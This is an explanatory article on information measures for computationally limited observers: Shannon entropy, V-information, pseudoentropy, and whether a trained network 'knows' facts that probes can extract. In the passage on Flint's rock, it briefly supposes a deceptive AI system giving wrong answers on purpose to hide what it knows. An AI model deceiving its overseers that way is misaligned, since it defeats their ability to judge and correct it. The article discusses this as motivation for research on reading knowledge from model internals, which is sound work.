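# Information for limited computation, and what trained models can be said to know

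## Why does Shannon information say too little about what a limited reasoner can know?

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to work out how fast a telephone or telegraph line could carry messages. His theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, assuming an observer who can perform any calculation on a signal, however long it takes. Real observers are more limited. A codebreaker has a limited number of computers, and a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic before it produces its next word. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers, and later logicians and machine-learning researchers, have developed accounts of information and knowledge for such observers. These accounts now bear on a practical dispute about whether a trained network knows a fact that it does not state but that outside procedures can sometimes extract from it.

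### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose X is a quantity that takes the value x with probability P(x). Learning that an unlikely value occurred is more informative than learning that a likely one did, and Shannon scored each value as log₂ 1/P(x), in units called bits. Entropy is the average score over all values:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/P(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has 0. Entropy also limits storage and transmission. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that no code can communicate values of X in fewer than H(X) bits on average, where H(X) is the entropy of X.

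Now add a second quantity Y, which the observer wants to predict from X. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once the observer has seen X. Mutual information is the drop:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent, and X is always as informative about Y as Y is about X.

Smart's textbook *Cryptography* gives a cipher small enough to check by hand. A sender chooses one of four messages, a, b, c or d, with probabilities 0.25, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.30. One of three secret keys determines which of four symbols is sent for each message. An eavesdropper knows the whole system except the key, and sees the symbol 2. Only c and d could have produced it, and the probability of d rises from 0.30 to about 0.86. Averaged over all four symbols, the eavesdropper's entropy about the message falls from 1.95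 bits to 1.08, so the mutual information between symbol and message is 0.87 bits.

The theorem that causes most of the trouble later is the data processing inequality. Let t be any function applied to X. Then

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Anyone who has X can calculate t(X), so t(X) cannot contain any information about Y that X lacks. The two sides are equal when the processing loses nothing relevant to Y, for instance when it can be reversed. This law is useful to an engineer designing a channel, because no processing at the receiving end can restore what the line has lost. But it holds only because "can calculate" allows unlimited computation.

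### The intercepted message

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with infinite computing power could decrypt them. But a reader with ordinary computers and no key can predict the plans no better than without the messages.

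The mutual information is high even when the reader lacks the key, because language is redundant. Pommerening (2000), in *Theoretical Security*, gives the example of the ciphertext XTJJA, which the sender made by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another. The doubled J fits "hello" but rules out "fruit", whatever the key. Longer ciphertexts rule out more messages, and Shannon calculated how quickly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A substitution cipher of this kind has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶). After 15 letters many messages remain plausible, but after 50 a single message usually has probability close to one. The switch from many plausible messages to one happens at a length of roughly the logarithm of the number of keys divided by the redundancy per letter, which is about 30 letters for this cipher.

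For a modern cipher with a 128-bit key, the same formula gives 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters, using Pommerening's estimate that English has 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. By Shannon's measure, 40 letters of encrypted English are therefore enough to determine the text almost completely. But finding the text by trying keys takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, and Smart's textbook already treats 2⁸⁰ operations as infeasible.

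The one-time pad is an exception. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. Every message of that length is equally compatible with the ciphertext, so seeing the ciphertext does not change the eavesdropper's probabilities, and the mutual information between message and ciphertext is zero. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which makes it impractical for most purposes. Nearly all encryption in use relies instead on the eavesdropper's limited computing power.

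The data processing inequality also implies that decryption, as a function t of the encrypted text, adds no information. Xu and colleagues consider RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Anyone with that key and unlimited time can recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two have identical mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict. Yet a reader, human or machine, can predict a great deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, and they propose a measure, V-information, that counts only the information a stated set of predictors can extract from a signal.

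Shannon deliberately left the difficulty of computation out of his measure of information. His 1949 paper identifies the eavesdropper's knowledge with the probabilities of the various messages given the ciphertext, which are well defined even if nobody could ever calculate them. It treats the amount of labor a solution takes separately, as "practical secrecy". Pommerening describes the theory's basic question as how much information about the plain text the ciphertext preserves, "no matter how difficult or expensive" the extraction. The omission was sensible for the engineering problem, but it becomes a fault when someone uses the measure to describe what a reader knows.

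### Three terms from cryptography

Cryptographers made "limited reader" precise by bounding the reader's running time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n. This standard of efficiency is generous, since it allows even n¹⁰⁰ steps, but it separates ordinary calculation from a search through all 2ⁿ keys.

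A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to undo. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but if x is chosen at random, any polynomial-time algorithm given only f(x) has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. "Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than one over any power of n, the length of x. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor the product.

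A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues mention the generator in JAX, a numerical computing library. It encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output, but to an efficient observer the output looks like a million coin tosses.

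Cryptographers conjecture that one-way functions and pseudorandom generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Cryptographers know how to build the generators from one-way functions, and the generators exist only if one-way functions do. The evidence for the conjecture is mostly a record of failed attacks. As Smart puts it, we never know whether there is a better algorithm than the best one found so far.

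### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a function built from a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each step does, and training adjusts them little by little to reduce the errors in the network's output. The steps are grouped into layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines its entries according to the weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. The network's hidden state at a layer is the vector it computes there for a given input. Researchers also call the numbers in this vector activations.

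A language model is a network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes hidden states for them layer by layer. To predict the next token it takes the last hidden state, h, and compares it with a vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token w is

P(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ exp(u_v · h)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The dot product u_w · h is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the exponential and the division turn these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, attaches it to the text, and repeats the whole procedure.

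This final step is a decoder, a procedure that takes a signal and outputs a prediction or an answer. A decryption program with the key built in is also a decoder. The difficulty arises because an outside observer doesn't have to use the decoder that the model came with.

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". A researcher then runs the model on the question paired with each candidate answer, and feeds the hidden states from a middle layer into a probe, a small classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe scores Canberra above Sydney, and it also scores the right answer above the model's wrong one on many other questions. Did the model know the capital of Australia?

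Mutual information does not help with this. A question with one right answer already determines that answer, in the sense that an observer with unlimited computing power and a full description of the world would have no uncertainty left. So the text of the question has all the mutual information with the answer that it could have, before any network processes it. The hidden states are a function of that text, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more. A network with random weights will usually turn different questions into different hidden states, and as long as it does, no mutual information is lost. The untrained network's hidden states then have as much mutual information with the correct capitals as the trained network's do, even though the researcher's small classifier would presumably do little better than guess on the untrained network.

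### Flint's rock

In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), the alignment researcher Alex Flint rejected the idea that knowledge accumulates in a region of a closed physical system whenever the region's mutual information with its surroundings rises. The researcher Rohin Shah summarized the objection, with Flint's approval, in the comments under the series' opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). Shah used the example of a rock. Light that has bounced off nearby objects strikes the rock and disturbs particular electrons in it, so the rock's microscopic state comes to depend on its surroundings and its mutual information with them rises. The same is true of nearly every region of space, so the definition credits almost everything with a great deal of knowledge.

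If an observer is unsure what else has hit the rock, the imprint is noisy to them, and the mutual information is smaller than it looks. But missing information can't explain the RSA case, where the encrypted text and the public key completely determine the message and the reader still can't recover it.

A commenter writing as duck_master instead defended mutual information as "basically the right definition" of knowledge, at least of knowledge about the world. On this view the rock is no counterexample. Someone who examined it at the quantum level for long enough could learn about human affairs from it, so the information is in the rock and may as well count as the rock's knowledge. What the rock knows also depends on the level of description, and as an ordinary macroscopic object it knows only its rough chemistry and larger fractures. The position is consistent and has the advantage of needing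 no theory of goals or agents, but it doesn't account for mathematical knowledge, as duck_master more or less admitted. The product of 384384 and 20201 has no entropy, yet duck_master did not know it before typing it into a calculator. For facts like that, the commenter used a different test, whether someone gives the right answer when asked or would bet heavily on it.

Flint agreed that the information is in the rock but considered this irrelevant. Flint wanted a way to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, because an owner who found that out might well switch it off. A vacuum cleaner that had only stored some videos of people would be less worrying, even if a patient analyst could derive the psychology from them. The definition also had to work from the machine's internals rather than its answers or bets, since a deceptive system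 could give wrong answers on purpose and accept losing money for a while.

Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, suggested using program length instead of probabilities. Under this definition, the region contains knowledge of a fact to the extent that the shortest program that outputs the fact gets shorter when given the region as input. Thompson soon withdrew the idea after noticing that a short program may still take an enormously long time to run.

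By the end of the exchange, duck_master had separated plain knowledge from "actionable" knowledge, which requires a representation simple enough for an agent to use with little difficulty. The example was a computer that records only cryptographic hashes of everything it observes. A hash is a short scrambled fingerprint that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The computer would have plain knowledge of the world but could not act on it without breaking the hashes.

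## How much does a signal tell a limited predictor?

V-information adapts Shannon's mutual information to a limited forecaster. If a forecaster's loss is log₂ 1/p bits, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened, then a 90% forecast has a loss of 0.15 bits if it comes true and 3.32 bits if it doesn't. Entropy is the lowest average loss that any forecaster can achieve, and mutual information is how far that loss drops once the forecaster sees X. To get V-information, Xu and colleagues limit the forecaster to a stated set V of rules for turning X into a forecast, and measure the same drop.

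### Predictive families

A predictor f takes a value x and outputs a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It must also output a distribution f[∅] when it receives no input, because the measure compares forecasts made with X to forecasts made without it. The set V of allowed predictors might contain a particular neural network under every possible setting of its weights, or it might contain every logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

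Xu and colleagues call a set of predictors V a predictive family only if it satisfies a condition named optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P whatever it receives, including ∅. The forecaster can therefore always disregard X.

Let X and Y be two unrelated fair coins, and let V contain a single predictor. Without input, it assigns a 50% probability to Y being heads. After seeing X, it assigns a 90% probability to Y matching X. Its loss is 1 bit without X. With X, it is right half the time, and its average loss is 1.74 bits. Subtracting the second loss from the first implies that X carries −0.74 bits of information about Y, which makes no sense for an observer who could have ignored X. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, notes that if a lone predictor assigns all its probability to one outcome,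 its loss can be infinite, which leaves the subtraction undefined.

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, since the best forecast available without X remains available with it. It also guarantees that V-information is zero when X and Y are independent, because any distribution a predictor outputs after seeing x is one the forecaster could have used without seeing it.

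Most ordinary models meet the condition, because setting the weights on the inputs to zero leaves a constant forecast. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends the condition to several inputs and gives an exception. If a network's first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training, that layer mixes the inputs, and the later layers cannot ignore one input and keep another.

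### V-entropy and V-information

The loss of the best predictor in V, with and without X, is the V-entropy of Y, and V-information is the difference:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[log₂ 1/f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[log₂ 1/f[∅](Y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here E is the average over the joint distribution of X and Y, and inf (the infimum) is taken over all f in V. The infimum is the lowest loss that members of V can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

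If V contains all functions, V-information equals mutual information. A predictor's average loss is Shannon's conditional entropy plus a penalty for the gap between its forecasts and the true conditional probabilities. The penalty is zero for a predictor that outputs exactly those probabilities, and V includes such a predictor when it contains all functions.

For a much smaller family, the V-information is the variance explained by linear regression. Let Y be a number, and let each predictor output a bell curve with variance ½, centered on a linear function of x. With natural logarithms, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear fit. This equals R² × Var(Y), where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. If a line explains 80% of a variance of 10, the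 V-information is 8 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits). Measuring Y in centimeters instead of meters would multiply the V-information by 10,000 but leave the mutual information unchanged.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information between the pair and Y is 1 bit.

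| a | b | ab | Y | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Logistic regression on the raw bits computes a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^−z). A good predictor needs negative scores for 00 and 11 and positive scores for 01 and 10. No weights can do this, because the scores for 00 and 11 add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for 01 and 10. Any weights that reduce the loss on some pairs increase it by at least as much on others, so the best choice is to set w₁, w₂ and c to zero and forecast 50% each time. The loss is then 1 bit with or without the input, so the V-information is 0.

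Now the predictor receives the product ab as a third input. The last column of the table equals Y, so the score z = w(a + b − 2ab − ½) has the right sign for every pair. With w = 20, the predictor assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99995, and the loss is below 0.0001 bits. A larger w brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The V-information is now 1 bit, the same as the mutual information, which hasn't changed.

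The same thing happens with noise. If Y flips 10% of the time, even an unlimited observer who sees both bits has 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Logistic regression on the raw bits still gets 0. With the product of the bits added as an input, it can assign 90% probability to the likelier value and gets the full 0.53 bits.

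So computing a function t of the input can raise V-information, as decryption does in the RSA example. The data processing inequality would hold for V-information if, for every f in V, V also contained the predictor that applies t and then f. Logistic regression cannot multiply two inputs, so it gains when the multiplication is done in advance. A network with a small hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or from the raw bits, so it would gain nothing from that step.

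Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say there is no violation because a feature only makes existing information easier to use. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, because Shannon's inequality still holds for mutual information, while the corresponding inequality for V-information is false.

Xu and colleagues also demonstrated the difference on videos of two handwritten digits moving around a screen. When the digits followed deterministic rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so Shannon's measure could not show which frames were close together in time. They used a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel as V. The V-information between frames fell as the frames got farther apart, and they used it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

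### Larger families

Adding predictors to a family never raises the best achievable loss. If V is contained in a larger family U, then H_V(Y) ≥ H_U(Y) and H_V(Y|X) ≥ H_U(Y|X). But V-information is the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), so enlarging the family can either raise or lower it.

Suppose Y is a fair coin toss and X is an accurate record of it, but the forecaster can only announce a 99% or 1% chance of heads. Without the record, the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of 1% half the time, and the average loss is 3.33 bits. With the record, the loss is 0.01 bits. The V-information is therefore 3.31 bits, more than three times the mutual information. If the forecaster can also announce 50%, the loss without the record drops to 1 bit and the loss with it stays the same, so the V-information falls to 0.99 bits. The larger family gets less V-information from X because its loss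 without X is lower.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives a condition under which a larger family gets at least as much V-information as a smaller one. If both families can represent the overall frequencies of Y's values, their losses without X are equal, so the larger family cannot get less. Nearly all the families researchers use meet this condition, but a family with a restricted range of forecasts may not.

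### Direction and order

Unlike mutual information, V-information isn't symmetric, and the arrow in I_V(X→Y) marks the direction of prediction. In the noiseless exclusive-or example, logistic regression gets 0 bits about Y from the raw pair. In the other direction, it predicts the pair from Y, with one score for each of the four possible pairs. Without Y, the loss is 2 bits. Y = 1 leaves only 01 and 10, while Y = 0 leaves only 00 and 11. The regression can represent both forecasts, so the loss drops to 1 bit and Y gives 1 bit of V-information about the pair.

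This also breaks the chain rule, under which Shannon's total uncertainty is the same in either order: H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). The regression's V-entropies add up to 2 + 1 = 3 bits when it predicts the pair and then Y, but 1 + 1 = 2 bits when it predicts Y and then the pair. An analyst therefore can't treat V-entropies as parts of a fixed total. A narrower chain rule still holds for inputs added one at a time to predict the same Y, because conditional V-information, which measures what an input adds to those the predictor already has, is a difference between two V-entropies of Y.

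Logistic regression is a weak family, but the asymmetry also appears in a strong one if one-way functions exist. Xu and colleagues point out that when V contains every polynomial-time predictor and h is one-way, X carries far more V-information about h(X) than h(X) carries about X. Finzi and colleagues proved a version for time-bounded entropy, a related measure for observers with limited running time. They assume a one-way permutation, a one-way function that maps each input to a different output of the same length. Predicting the output first and then the input gives a higher total time-bounded entropy than the reverse order, and the gap grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

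They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a simple rule for updating a row of cells. Researchers believe this rule is hard to run backwards. The network's loss fell to the Shannon entropy when it predicted forwards, but stayed above that level when it predicted backwards.

### Estimating it from data

An analyst usually has N examples of X and Y and does not know their true distribution. The obvious estimate, Î_V, uses the predictors in V with the lowest average loss on those examples. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

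|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Every forecast's log-probability must lie between −B and B, so that one confident mistake cannot dominate the average. The number δ sets the confidence level. The second term on the right is the ordinary sampling error of an average, which halves when N quadruples.

R is the Rademacher complexity of the log-probabilities that V can produce. It measures how closely the best predictor in V can match random plus or minus signs assigned to the N examples, averaged over many draws of the signs. If V can match any pattern of signs, it can also fit noise.

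Suppose X is a long random string and Y is an unrelated coin toss, so the true V-information is 0. Given 1,000 examples, a family of all functions includes one that predicts every result in the sample perfectly, so the estimate is about 1 bit. More data corrects the estimate only once strings begin to repeat. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, N. It depends on the length (norm) of the input vectors but not on how many entries they have. However, a family that is too simple may miss the relationship between X and Y.

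The guarantee is loose in practice. If no forecast goes below 1%, B is about 4.6. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, which is more than a third of the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question (1 bit). But mutual information has no comparable guarantee for complicated data, and one popular estimator of it cannot exceed log N when it processes N examples at a time.

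To estimate V-information for text, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune (further train) two copies of a pretrained language model, one on inputs with their labels and the other on the labels with an empty string as input. They then compare the two losses on held-out examples, where memorizing the training data raises the loss instead of lowering it. They tested this on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. V-information was lowest after ten passes through the training data, although accuracy had barely declined, because the models had become less sure of the right labels but still usually chose them.

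But training may not find the best predictor in V. If the predictor trained with the input falls short of the best one, the estimate will usually be too low. Zhang and colleagues, who test datasets for unwanted shortcuts, treat any estimate under 0.01 bits as zero, since an estimate can be slightly above or below 0 when the true value is 0.

### Single examples

V-information is an average, and Ethayarajh and colleagues broke it down by example. Let g be the best predictor in V without the input and g′ the best with it. The pointwise V-information of an example (x, y) is

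PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Pointwise V-information measures how much the input raised the log-probability of the correct label, and its average over the distribution is the V-information. It can be negative for a single example, though the average can't. In the noisy exclusive-or example with the product added, g gives 50% and g′ gives 90% to the likelier value. When Y hasn't flipped, the pointwise value is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. When Y has flipped, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, because the input made the wrong value likelier. Averaging these with weights 0.9 and 0.1 recovers the V-information of 0.53 bits.

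A model can answer correctly and still get a negative value. Suppose 80% of labels are "yes" and the model assigns "yes" a probability of 60% on an example whose label is "yes". Its best guess is right, but the value is negative because the input made the model less confident in "yes" than the base rate alone would.

Very negative pointwise values are useful for finding bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The sentence "Cynthia chewed." had a value of −3.51 bits. It was labeled "ungrammatical", which they considered a mistake because "chew" doesn't need an object.

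The average pointwise value over part of a dataset is not that part's V-information, because g and g′ are the best predictors for the whole distribution. If every example in the part has the same label, its own V-information is 0, because always predicting that label would be perfect.

### Shop listings written for machines

The largest recent application, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), asked whether online sellers had changed their product descriptions in ways that affect AI shopping agents without making the descriptions worse for human buyers. Frey and Ethayarajh collected more than six million listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, about 1.06 million of them from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read each listing and chose "select" or "pass". Frey and Ethayarajh then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model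 from Meta, to predict the choice with and without the text of the listing. They trained separate models for the earlier and later periods, using roughly equal numbers of the two choices.

Listings from before ChatGPT contained 0.645 bits about the agent's choice, and later listings contained 0.143 bits more. A balanced choice between two options has 1 bit of entropy, so the largest possible rise was 0.355 bits, and the actual rise was about 40% of that. The rise means that the agent's choices became more predictable from the text, which could come from clearer reasons to reject a product as well as clearer reasons to pick it.

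Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations. When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings without changing the facts, the figure rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't account for the change. Descriptions of prescription drugs, which follow standard templates, showed no shift. Controlling for price, ratings, reviews and discounts reduced the rise to 0.117 bits, and most of the estimates with other models and prompts were between 0.09 and 0.17. The study is observational, so it cannot establish what caused the change or whether sellers intended it.

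Human-usable information changed by −0.015 bits, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.014. This figure is less comparable with the machine figure than the shared unit suggests, because the two were measured quite differently. The machine figure came from fine-tuning with and without a listing. People can't be fine-tuned, so respondents estimated how likely another person would be to guess their choice from the listing.

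### What the choice of family leaves open

The definition leaves the choice of V to the analyst. Hewitt and colleagues describe this choice as a hypothesis about the form of the relationship between the two variables, which the analyst should justify on grounds outside the theory. Two measurements of one collection of tweets, labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, show how much the result can depend on V. With BERT, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits about the label in the full text and 0.490 in the offensive words alone, or 68% of the total. With DistilGPT2, another small language model, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 and 0.563 bits, or 87%. Their procedures also differed, so the models may not explain the whole gap, but the share of the information in the offensive words has no single value for this dataset.

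The same problem affects comparisons of two networks. In a test called stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trainable adapter. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that the result measures usable information relative to the adapters allowed. Two sets of hidden states can appear different when the adapters are restricted, for example to rotations, and identical when more flexible adapters are allowed.

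Choosing the wrong family of predictors can do practical harm when someone wants to show that information is absent. Xu and colleagues examined methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a person's data before another system uses it. These methods train a new representation of the data until a particular neural network, acting as an attacker, can no longer recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, the protection worked against the type of attacker used in training. Other types of neural network extracted more information about the attribute, so low V-information for one family does not guarantee low V-information for another.

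V-information measures how well the best predictor in V can use a signal, so it can be high even when the system that holds the signal does not use it well. In Wu's example, two systems store the same bit, which equals the right answer. One uses the bit and is always correct, while the other is wrong half the time. For any family V that contains the right predictor, both stored states carry 1 bit of V-information about the answer.

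The infimum is also taken over predictors that nobody has a practical way to find. Hewitt and colleagues note that V-information does not measure how many examples it would take to learn the right predictor. Suppose an opponent encrypts every message with one fixed RSA key, and V contains all programs that finish within an hour on a laptop. One of those programs has the private key written into it, so the encrypted messages have high V-information about the original messages, even though an eavesdropper doesn't know which program it is. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking V to be a class of language-processing functions, which presumably includes no such program. Cryptographers avoid it by treating the key as random, so a program with one particular key built in is almost always useless.

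## When does a message look random to every efficient observer?

Cryptographers usually avoid picking one neural network or regression as V. They let V contain every program that runs in polynomial time, and ask whether any of them could learn something from a message. Their basic tool is a test, which is a program that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. Let P and Q be two distributions over strings whose length is polynomial in n. P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test T, the difference

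|Pr[T(P) = 1] − Pr[T(Q) = 1]|

is negligible in n. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this definition in 1984. If T could run for any length of time, the largest possible difference would be the ordinary statistical distance between P and Q.

A message looks random to every efficient observer if no efficient test can distinguish it from fair coin tosses, so a single test that can is enough to show that it doesn't look random to all of them. Suppose the first 99 bits of a 100-bit message are fair coin tosses and the last bit makes the number of ones even. Any 99 of the bits are perfectly random, but a test that checks whether the number of ones is even accepts all of these messages and only half of those made from 100 fair coin tosses.

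Some widely used random number generators have a similar weakness. A linear congruential generator multiplies its last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after a division. Its output passes many standard statistical tests, but *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) cites a polynomial-time test that it fails. An attacker can use any feasible test, so a secure generator must pass all of them.

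### Pseudoentropy

Pseudoentropy extends this idea to distributions that look only partly random. A distribution Y has pseudoentropy at least k if it is indistinguishable from some distribution Z with at least k bits of Shannon entropy. Håstad and colleagues, who called this quantity computational entropy, also required that an efficient algorithm can generate samples of Z. *Computational Entropy* (Vadhan, 2019) leaves out this condition. Håstad and colleagues used pseudoentropy to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. They used the function to construct a distribution with slightly more pseudoentropy than entropy, then combined many copies of it and hashed the result to make it indistinguishable from coin tosses.

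The pseudoentropy of Y is best understood as the highest entropy among the distributions that efficient tests cannot distinguish from Y. Vadhan points out that it would be useless to say Y has pseudoentropy at most k whenever it is indistinguishable from some distribution with at most k bits of entropy, because every distribution would qualify for a very small k. If Z is chosen at random from a list of samples drawn from Y, and the list is slightly longer than any polynomial in n, efficient tests cannot tell Z from Y, yet the entropy of Z is at most the logarithm of the list's length.

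If the observer has a signal X, the tests also take X as input. The pseudoentropy of Y given X is the highest H(Z|X) among all Z for which the pairs (X, Y) and (X, Z) are indistinguishable.

### Stretching a 128-bit seed

Suppose a generator G stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 1,000-bit output, with a different output for each seed. "Polynomial" describes how running time grows with input length, so when the seed length is fixed, we need a specific time limit instead. Assume that no test running for fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps can tell G's output from coin tosses.

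G can produce only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output has 128 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited time could recognize the output by running G on every seed and looking for a match. This test always accepts G's output and accepts a random string with probability 2⁻⁸⁷², but the test takes far more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. To an efficient observer, all 1,000-bit strings seem equally likely, so the output's pseudoentropy is about 1,000 bits.

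| What the observer has | Entropy of the output (bits) | Pseudoentropy of the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 | about 1,000 |
| The first 500 bits of the output | about 0 | about 500 |
| 100 bits of the seed | 28 | 28 |
| The whole seed | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, an unlimited observer can almost always work out the remaining 500 bits, because a wrong seed is very unlikely to match the first 500 (assuming G scatters its outputs like a random function). The efficient observer learns the first 500 bits but nothing about the rest. In the third row, only 2²⁸ seeds remain, about 268 million, and an ordinary computer can try them all. So 100 bits of the seed reduce the efficient observer's uncertainty by about 972 bits. Someone who has the whole seed can run G once and have no uncertainty left.

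### Guessing and compressing

Entropy also limits compression, and in 1982 Andrew Yao proposed a version of this limit in which the compressor and decompressor must both be efficient. Another approach is to measure how often an efficient program can guess the message.

Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, compared these two measures with pseudoentropy. They based all three on min-entropy, which is log₂ 1/p for the likeliest value's probability p, instead of Shannon entropy. Suppose a user picks the password "password" half the time and a random 100-bit string otherwise. The Shannon entropy is 51 bits, but the min-entropy is 1 bit, because an attacker's best guess works half the time. Defined through min-entropy, the three measures agree when computation is unlimited, but they can differ widely when it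 is limited. For a string Y, given side information X, the definitions are:

- Pseudo-min-entropy is at least k if (X, Y) is indistinguishable from some (X, Z) in which even an unlimited guesser finds Z from X with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.
- Unpredictability entropy is at least k if no efficient program guesses Y from X with probability above 2⁻ᵏ. (The full definition allows a look-alike to replace Y here as well.)
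- Yao entropy is at least k if no efficient compressor and decompressor, both given X, can shorten Y to m bits and recover it with probability noticeably above 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

High pseudo-min-entropy implies high unpredictability entropy, which implies high Yao entropy. The second implication holds because a good compressor can be used to guess Y. If Y compresses to m bits, a program can pick m bits at random, which match the compressed form of Y with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and decompress them.

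The converses can fail. Let f be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output, let Y be a random input, and let X = f(Y). No efficient program can guess Y from X except with negligible probability. But an efficient test can apply f to a proposed value and compare the result with X. Any look-alike must pass this test almost always, so it almost always equals Y, and the pseudo-min-entropy is close to zero. Websites that store hashed passwords rely on the same property, since they can check a password but can't work it out from the hash.

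Hsiao and colleagues also constructed a pair (X, Y) in which Y has high Yao entropy but low pseudo-min-entropy given X. X is a public random string. Y consists of a generator's output and a zero-knowledge proof that the generator produced it, which anyone can check against X without learning the seed. This check is efficient, and with an n-bit seed, at most 2³ⁿ combinations of output and proof pass it for almost every X, so the pseudo-min-entropy is at most about 3n bits. But the proof does not help an efficient compressor, because a program can fake a convincing proof and a matching public string for truly random bits, which cannot be compressed. The Yao entropy is therefore at least the length of the generator's output, which can be any polynomial in n.

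This construction assumes that it is hard to recognize squares modulo a product of two large primes, and it requires the side information X. As of 2007, it was still an open question whether high Yao entropy implies high pseudo-min-entropy without side information.

### The Vadhan–Zheng theorem

For short labels, prediction and pseudoentropy are much more closely related. The relationship uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q over the same values is

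D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y))

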